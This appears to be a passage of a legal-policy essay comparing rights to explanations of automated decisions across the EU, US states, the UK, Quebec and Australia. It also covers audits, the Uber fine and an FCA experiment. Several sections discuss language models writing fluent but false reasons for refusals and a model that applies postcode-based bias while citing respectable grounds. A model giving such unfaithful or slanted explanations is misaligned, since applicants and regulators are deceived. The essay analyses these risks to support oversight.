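Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, bases on the system's output. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

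The right in Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides it. A borrower refused entirely by software would normally use the GDPR, and one refused by a loan officer who used a credit score would use the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 therefore matters most to people such as job applicants rejected by a recruiter who used an AI system, because the GDPR may not cover them.

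It is less clear when people can start using their right under Article 86 of the AI Act. The EU reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026 on the AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of revisions to its digital laws, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this part entered into force on 27 July and postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 isn't in the chapter that sets out those duties, but it only gives a right against organisations that use high-risk systems. Anyone who relies on it before December 2027 can expect an argument about whether it applies yet.

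The part of the package on the GDPR has moved more slowly. The Commission's text dates from 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under this text Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then produced their own draft, and EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Neither text changes the law until the Parliament and the governments adopt it. A narrower Article 22 would leave fewer decisions to explain. The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse, or charge for, Article 15 access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. That could affect people who want an explanation, since they have to request it under Article 15.

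The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to turn into national law by 2 December 2026, gives couriers, drivers and other platform workers the most detailed rights. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must send a written statement of reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and adequately substantiated reply.

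The phrase "adequately substantiated" comes closer to requiring a justification than anything in the GDPR. If a platform suspends a courier for fraud, a faithful statement that its software gave him a fraud score of 0.91 would explain the suspension without substantiating it. He could reasonably expect the reply to contain some evidence of fraud. The deadline for the first statement limits how long a platform can search for reasons, but the platform could still decide in the morning and have a language model write the reasons by evening. The Chenery rule for American agencies has the same gap.

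### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they take an adverse action, such as refusing an application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, impose this duty whether a person or a machine made the decision. The creditor must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

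The reasons a creditor gives must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, the creditor cannot just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. An official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and that the creditor must disclose every factor that was a principal reason.

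The commentary also describes ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. With the averages from the earlier SHAP example, the invented applicant is six points below for her postcode, two below for her income and five above for her payment record. Her postcode would come first, so an American lender that sent her the letter about income would have left out the main reason.

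This rule removes some of the freedom to choose the comparison group when using SHAP. Comparing the applicant only with other people in flagged postcodes made her postcode's contribution disappear. The commentary's other suggested method compares her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. A creditor may use another method only if it produces substantially similar results.

The applicant still wouldn't learn much, because a creditor doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, or show that the factor is a good one. A few words naming her place of residence might be enough. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. This disclosure explains the decision without justifying it, which is partly why it is useful. An odd reason is easier to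 notice in a short list than in a paragraph of argument that might make it seem normal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, said in guidance in 2022 that a creditor can't use a model too complex for it to understand if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In further guidance in 2023, the Bureau warned creditors not to pick the closest item on a sample checklist if it didn't reflect the real reason. These documents interpret existing duties in the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing them would remove a clear warning to lenders but wouldn't permit inaccurate reasons.

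The 2022 position is hard for a lender to meet if it lets a language model decide. The model will give reasons for any refusal, usually specific ones, but the lender cannot know whether they are accurate without testing them by methods like those in the previous section. None of those methods yet reliably identifies causes that nobody thought to look for.

### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions, but it never took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires organisations to give people information. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments.

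The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if a human made the decision. However, lawyers report in Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) that the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt, which would leave out many decisions about public benefits.

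Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information about the system and the data, correct mistakes, and ask for a human review. The organisation only has to offer a review where that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, have the authority to change the outcome, and not simply default to the system's output.

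The statute doesn't require decision-makers to give the principal reasons for a decision. A lender could tell an applicant that it refused her loan and that its officer considered a score from a credit-scoring system. That would describe the decision and the system's role without explaining why she was refused.

The legislature left the details to rules. An August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required much more than the statute. Organisations had to state the principal reasons specifically, and the draft rejected references to internal standards in nearly the same terms as Regulation B. If a reason rested on an inference about the person, the organisation had to identify the inference and the data behind it. The draft's example was a job applicant rejected because the employer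 had inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and where she lived. An organisation that relied on a score also had to disclose it.

The draft required all such notices to be accurate and prohibited writing or presenting them in a deceptive, false or misleading way. The prohibition matters for the letter about income, which contains no false figure, because a letter can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Few other rules on explanation address this so directly.

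The August wording may no longer apply, because a second draft in October changed what notices must contain, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department adopted the rules on 19 November and that they become final 20 days after publication. It also confirms that a creditor can use the notice it already sends under federal law if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

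Enforcement is on hold. xAI has sued to block the law, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that a court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion and might not do so. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the statute gives individuals no right to sue. Before going to court, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation.

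The statute's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review, and its definition of important decisions excludes the communication of decisions. A lender could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover a language model it uses to write decision letters. Even so, if another system had scored the applicant, the lender would still owe her a notice about that system. But if an officer made the decision alone and a model then wrote persuasive reasons for it, the statute might not apply at all.

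### California

California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy act, also take effect on 1 January 2027. If a person asks, a business must explain how the technology processed their information to produce its output and how the business used that output in the decision, but it does not have to justify the decision.

California's rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's law. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that California counts only technology that completely or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, adds that many systems may fall outside the rules because the privacy act has a limited scope. For example, the act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, including much of what a lender knows about its applicants. A Californian who is refused a loan will therefore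 usually learn more from Regulation B than from the state's rules.

### The UK, Quebec and Australia

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that generally allow significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, except when they involve sensitive data such as health records. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK also kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, so an applicant there can make much the same argument as CK. But British courts don't have to follow recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, and they may interpret "meaningful" differently.

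Quebec's privacy law has clearer wording. A business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". She can correct the information and put her case to an employee who is able to review the decision. The phrase "led to" makes this a duty to explain, and the mention of parameters suggests that businesses must give more detail than American lenders have to. A business may escape the duty by involving a human, since the law covers only decisions made "exclusively" by automated processing.

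Australia will require much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its privacy act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty is to the public in general, so it applies even if no applicant has been refused. An applicant could learn from the policy that a lender's software uses addresses, but not that she was refused a loan because of her own address.

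### What the two letters would breach

The table compares the wording of these rules with the two misleading letters to the invented applicant. One letter cites housing costs, which the lender never considered. The other says her income is too low, although the lender approves people who earn less and live elsewhere. In each case, the lender is assumed to be covered by the rule and to tell her nothing beyond the letter.

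| Rule | Letter about housing costs | Letter about income |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Breach | Breach, as she can't tell that it used her postcode |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Probable breach | Open to argument |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probable breach | Open to argument |
| Regulation B | Breach | Breach, as it omits a principal reason |
| Colorado's statute without its rules | Reasons needn't be given | Reasons needn't be given |
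| Colorado's August draft rules | Breach | Breach, as it is misleading |
| California | Breach | Probable breach |
| UK | Probable breach | Open to argument |
| Quebec | Breach | Breach, as it omits a principal factor |
| Australia | No letter required | No letter required |

The rules that both letters break tie the stated reasons to what happened, with phrases such as "actually applied", "actually considered or scored" and "led to the decision". The EU's newer laws are vaguer. They require explanations to be clear, comprehensible or meaningful, and a fluent letter can easily seem to be all three. A false account of an assessment isn't really an explanation of it, and courts will probably read the newer laws in light of *Dun & Bradstreet*. But an official who checks only whether a letter is clear and complete could approve the one about housing costs.

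The letter about income is harder to fault under these rules because her income was part of the calculation. A lender could call income a main element of the decision and claim that the letter left out only a detail. Regulation B and Quebec's law handle this better because they require decision-makers to give the principal reasons or factors, so an applicant can object to missing reasons as well as false ones.

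Colorado's statute shows the risk of requiring decision-makers to disclose only a system's role in a decision. Without the rules, a lender could comply by briefly describing that role, then add whatever reasons it liked. A false reason might still break other laws against deceiving consumers, but it would not make the required notice incomplete.

Even the most strictly worded rule may not expose slanted reasoning. In the earlier example, a language model judged the applicant's debts more harshly because of her postcode. "Debts too high relative to income" is specific, and the model did consider it, so the lender could claim to have given the principal reason under Regulation B. Someone challenging the refusal could reply that the postcode was also a principal reason, since the refusal depended on it, but they would first have to discover that the postcode had affected the decision.

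The GDPR gives her a somewhat better argument. The lender has to explain the principles it actually applied, and in this example it applied a stricter debt limit in some postcodes than in others. A letter that cites only her debts leaves that out. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this reading, because *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned a scoring company with a fixed method, which could have written its principles down. A lender that relies on a language model may not know that it applies a stricter limit in some postcodes.

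## How regulators and auditors check the reasons they are given

A supervisor who receives the invented lender's letter about housing costs can ask whether the lender gave the applicant a reason, whether that reason matches how it decided, and whether the ground is lawful and sound. The letter does give a reason, so a supervisor who checks only that letters went out will be satisfied. But the reason doesn't match the decision, because the lender's rule uses the applicant's postcode and not housing costs. Nobody will ask whether the postcode is a lawful ground until somebody finds out that the lender used it.

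Each question needs different evidence, and different people hold it.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the applicant get reasons? | The letter and its date | The lender and the applicant |
| Do they match how the lender decided? | The data it used, the exact version of the model, what employees did, and a way to rerun the case with changes | The lender, its software supplier and the model's developer |
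| Is the ground lawful and sound? | Decisions and repayments by group, and the lender's reasons for its policy | The lender, though it may not record ethnic origin |

An auditor who can rerun cases doesn't need many files to check whether the letters are true. The lender refused 60 of its last 1,000 applicants only because of the postcode deduction. If the auditor picks 50 of the 1,000 files at random and reruns each with an unflagged postcode, the chance that at least one refusal turns into an approval is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. She can then check whether that applicant's letter mentions a postcode. Without access to the model, she would have only the plausible reasons in the letters and couldn't run this test.

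Judging the ground itself takes more files and more time. The auditor would need about 600 borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in default rates from the earlier example (5% against 2%). She would also have to wait until the loans had run long enough for borrowers to default.

### Records that nobody kept

Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lending decision may depend on a developer's model, another company's software and the lender's own business rules. Businesses that connect their systems to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing of the output.

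A log of inputs and outputs can prove that the applicant got a letter, but not that the reasons in it were true. Suppose a language model refused her application in March and its developer replaced the model in June. In October an auditor reruns the application on the new model, first with an unflagged postcode and then with the original one, and the model approves it both times. The new model may just be more lenient, so the auditor has learned nothing about why the old one refused the applicant.

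Records of what employees did are just as important. A lender that claims an officer reviewed every refusal should be able to show when she opened each file, how long she spent on it and how often she overruled the software. The time alone is weak evidence that she reviewed a file, since she may have left it open while doing something else.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The EDPB's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without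 meaning to complete them, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, and Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

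Uber strongly disagrees with the decision and considers the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), a spokesperson said the fraud suspensions ended in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. Uber says its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions.

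Uber and the authority therefore disagree about whether a person decided to close those accounts. Records of who opened each driver's file, and when, could help settle the question.

The case seems to have been decided on missing human involvement and missing information, not on the quality of Uber's reasons. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint, cites the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. Neither official summary contains a finding that Uber gave a driver a false reason or suspected innocent people. Under Article 22, an automatic suspension could be unlawful even if the driver had taken the detours. The breach of Article 13 concerns what Uber told drivers when it collected their data, usually well before any suspension.

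An authority can prove breaches like these without rerunning a fraud model, which makes the rules easier to enforce. But a company could respond by paying someone to approve each suspension and having a language model write the driver a courteous explanation, without improving any of its reasons. The authority would then need records that businesses often don't keep to find out whether the employee really reviewed the cases and whether the explanations were true.

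The complaint came from 171 French drivers, through a human rights association. One driver can argue that his suspension was a mistake, but he can't tell from his own case whether Uber treats everyone that way. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation, who drew a similar distinction between individual and collective challenges. The experts discussed a model that the French family benefits agency uses to predict fraud, which covers about 13 million households and flags 100,000 a year for investigation. The model is a logistic regression, so the agency could show people its weights. But the experts stressed that explaining a system and letting people contest it are both ineffective if the policy behind it is flawed.

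### What standards and supervisors ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out four principles for explanations in 2021:

- a system gives evidence or reasons for its output
- the people who receive them can understand them
- they correctly reflect how the system produced the output
- the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output

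NIST treats the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the decision. The lender's letter about the postcode would therefore meet its principle on explanation accuracy, and the letter about housing costs would not. None of NIST's principles covers whether the reason for a decision is lawful, and organisations don't have to follow them.

Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a bank understands its own models. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, warned that explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors might still accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. That trade is reasonable when the bank mainly risks its own money, but a refused applicant benefits little from the model's better performance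 and still needs a true reason for the refusal.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May 2026, so the final text may differ. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to test regularly for bias, with a review every month, and to tell candidates how to challenge a decision. The ICO thinks general information or a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough.

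A monthly bias review would use the outcome data that an auditor needs to judge a stated reason. If an employer rejected women more often than equally qualified men, the review could find this even if every rejection letter gave a respectable reason. It wouldn't identify which letters were false, and it would miss any false letter that had nothing to do with group membership.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the commission's work on AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the commission tries to influence a product's design before it processes anyone's data. This is the best time to ask for the records that Jankov and Piernot find missing, because a company can't log a prompt it has already thrown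 away. But there are no decisions to check before launch, so the commission can't yet know whether the reasons people receive will be true. Only about one of the report's more than 60 pages covers automated decision-making.

### Whether explanation methods give supervisors what they need

A lender may give a supervisor LIME or SHAP output as evidence of how its model decides. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared such methods with the requirements of several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and fiduciary duties. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods don't fully meet those needs, especially for correctness and for estimating how confident anyone can be that an explanation is right.

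A SHAP figure given without a confidence estimate is a practical problem for a supervisor, because it looks equally precise whichever comparison group the lender chose.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more optimistic. It turns the AI Act's duties into a checklist of three properties: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Engineers score each method on these properties and choose one that meets the legal minimum. This could help lawyers and engineers agree on what a method provides. But a method can score well and still produce a bad explanation. DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactual explanations, scores 5 on one property because its what-if statements are correct. The lender's counterfactual about an extra 2,000 euros is also correct, but it leaves out the postcode.

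Legal experts may not be able to use explanations of automated decisions. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed such explanations to legal experts and practitioners and asked for their views on them under the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They would presumably have the same trouble if a lender submitted such explanations in a dispute, so a regulator needs staff who can rerun the model as well as staff who know the law.

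### An experiment with wrong credit decisions

Regulators can also test whether explanations help the people who receive them. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, did this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. They asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant and either accepted the algorithm's decision or challenged it. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for each right answer.

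One application was a correct acceptance and one a correct rejection. The other three were wrong rejections:

- The algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts, and ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using just 11% of the available credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider important facts, such as an income of £280,000.

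Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the average for past applicants, but didn't show which data the algorithm had used. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used, with their importance and effect. The third added averages and sources to those facts, and the fourth also gave the exact rule. For the accepted application, the rule was to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the explanations.

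The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly. Some figures may be a point out because of rounding.

| Decision | All the data | Facts used | Facts used, averages and sources | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Correct rejection | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Relied on one fact | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
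| Ignored important facts | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| All five | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |

People were good at spotting wrong data, whatever they were shown, because they could compare the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile. They were much worse at spotting a bad rule, and seeing the rule made them worse. When the algorithm had ignored important facts, 69% of those who saw the rule accepted the wrong rejection, compared with 49% of those who saw all the data.

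The participants' impressions did not match how well they spotted mistakes. Only 62% of those who saw all the data thought they had been given enough information, compared with 78% of those who also saw the rule. The first group was also the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. A lender that chose its letters by asking customers whether they felt well informed would pick the explanation that left them least able to spot a mistake.

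All four explanations in the experiment were true. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and didn't ask whether it was a good rule. They didn't design the experiment to test this, but it fits the results. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a faithful explanation will prompt people to object.

The comparison with the full list of data is less clear-cut because the list showed the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, £43,166, which drew attention to the facts the algorithm had ignored. Participants in the other groups could find the income in the applicant's profile, but the explanations they were given left it out. The effect of the rule is easier to interpret because the last two columns differ only in whether participants saw it. Adding the rule lowered the share of right answers by 12 percentage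 points in one case and five in another.

The overall scores also depend on the mix of cases. Three of the four rejections were wrong, so a participant who agreed with the one acceptance and challenged every rejection would have scored four out of five, or 80%. Most participants didn't do this, since more than 90% accepted the correct rejection, but the test still rewarded suspicion more than real life does. The researchers also counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own simplified prediction of who would miss a payment. A participant who thought debt collection accounts should rule out even a rich applicant may have disagreed with the researchers about lending rather than overlooked anything.

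No participant saw a false explanation. Researchers could test whether people catch false reasons less often than bad rules by adding a letter like the invented lender's, which gives a respectable reason the algorithm never used. The FCA's rules already require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their messages help customers make well-informed decisions. Belton and colleagues stress that their study sets no expectations for firms, but a lender could copy its basic design by sending test readers letters about decisions it knows are wrong.

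### Testing reasons that a language model wrote

It is unclear whether any regulator checks that the reasons a language model gives for its decisions are true. The FCA has published research on pilots of language models that give consumers guidance, and has proposed pilots for testing live AI models. It regards testing as a way for firms to learn what outcomes their customers get. Testers can compare guidance about savings with known facts, but they cannot check in the same way whether the reason a model gives for a refusal is what led to it.

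European data protection authorities already have the legal power to demand information and get access to a company's equipment, so time may be a bigger obstacle than the law. The French drivers first complained in 2020, and the fine came in 2026. If a lender had used a rented language model in 2020, the developer would probably have withdrawn it long before anybody reran a case.

The lender could run the tests when it makes the decisions and keep the results. For example, each year it could pick 200 refusals at random, make five altered versions of each application with a different fact changed in each, and run the original and every altered version 20 times. That makes 200 × 6 × 20 = 24,000 runs, about as much computing as deciding 24,000 applications. An authority investigating six years later could then compare the refusal letters with the results, even if the model no longer existed.

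The authority would have to prevent the lender from choosing only convenient facts to test. A lender that tested income, debts and employment every year could build an impressive record without ever testing the effect of changing an applicant's postcode. The authority could choose some of the facts itself and announce them only after the lender had sent that year's letters.
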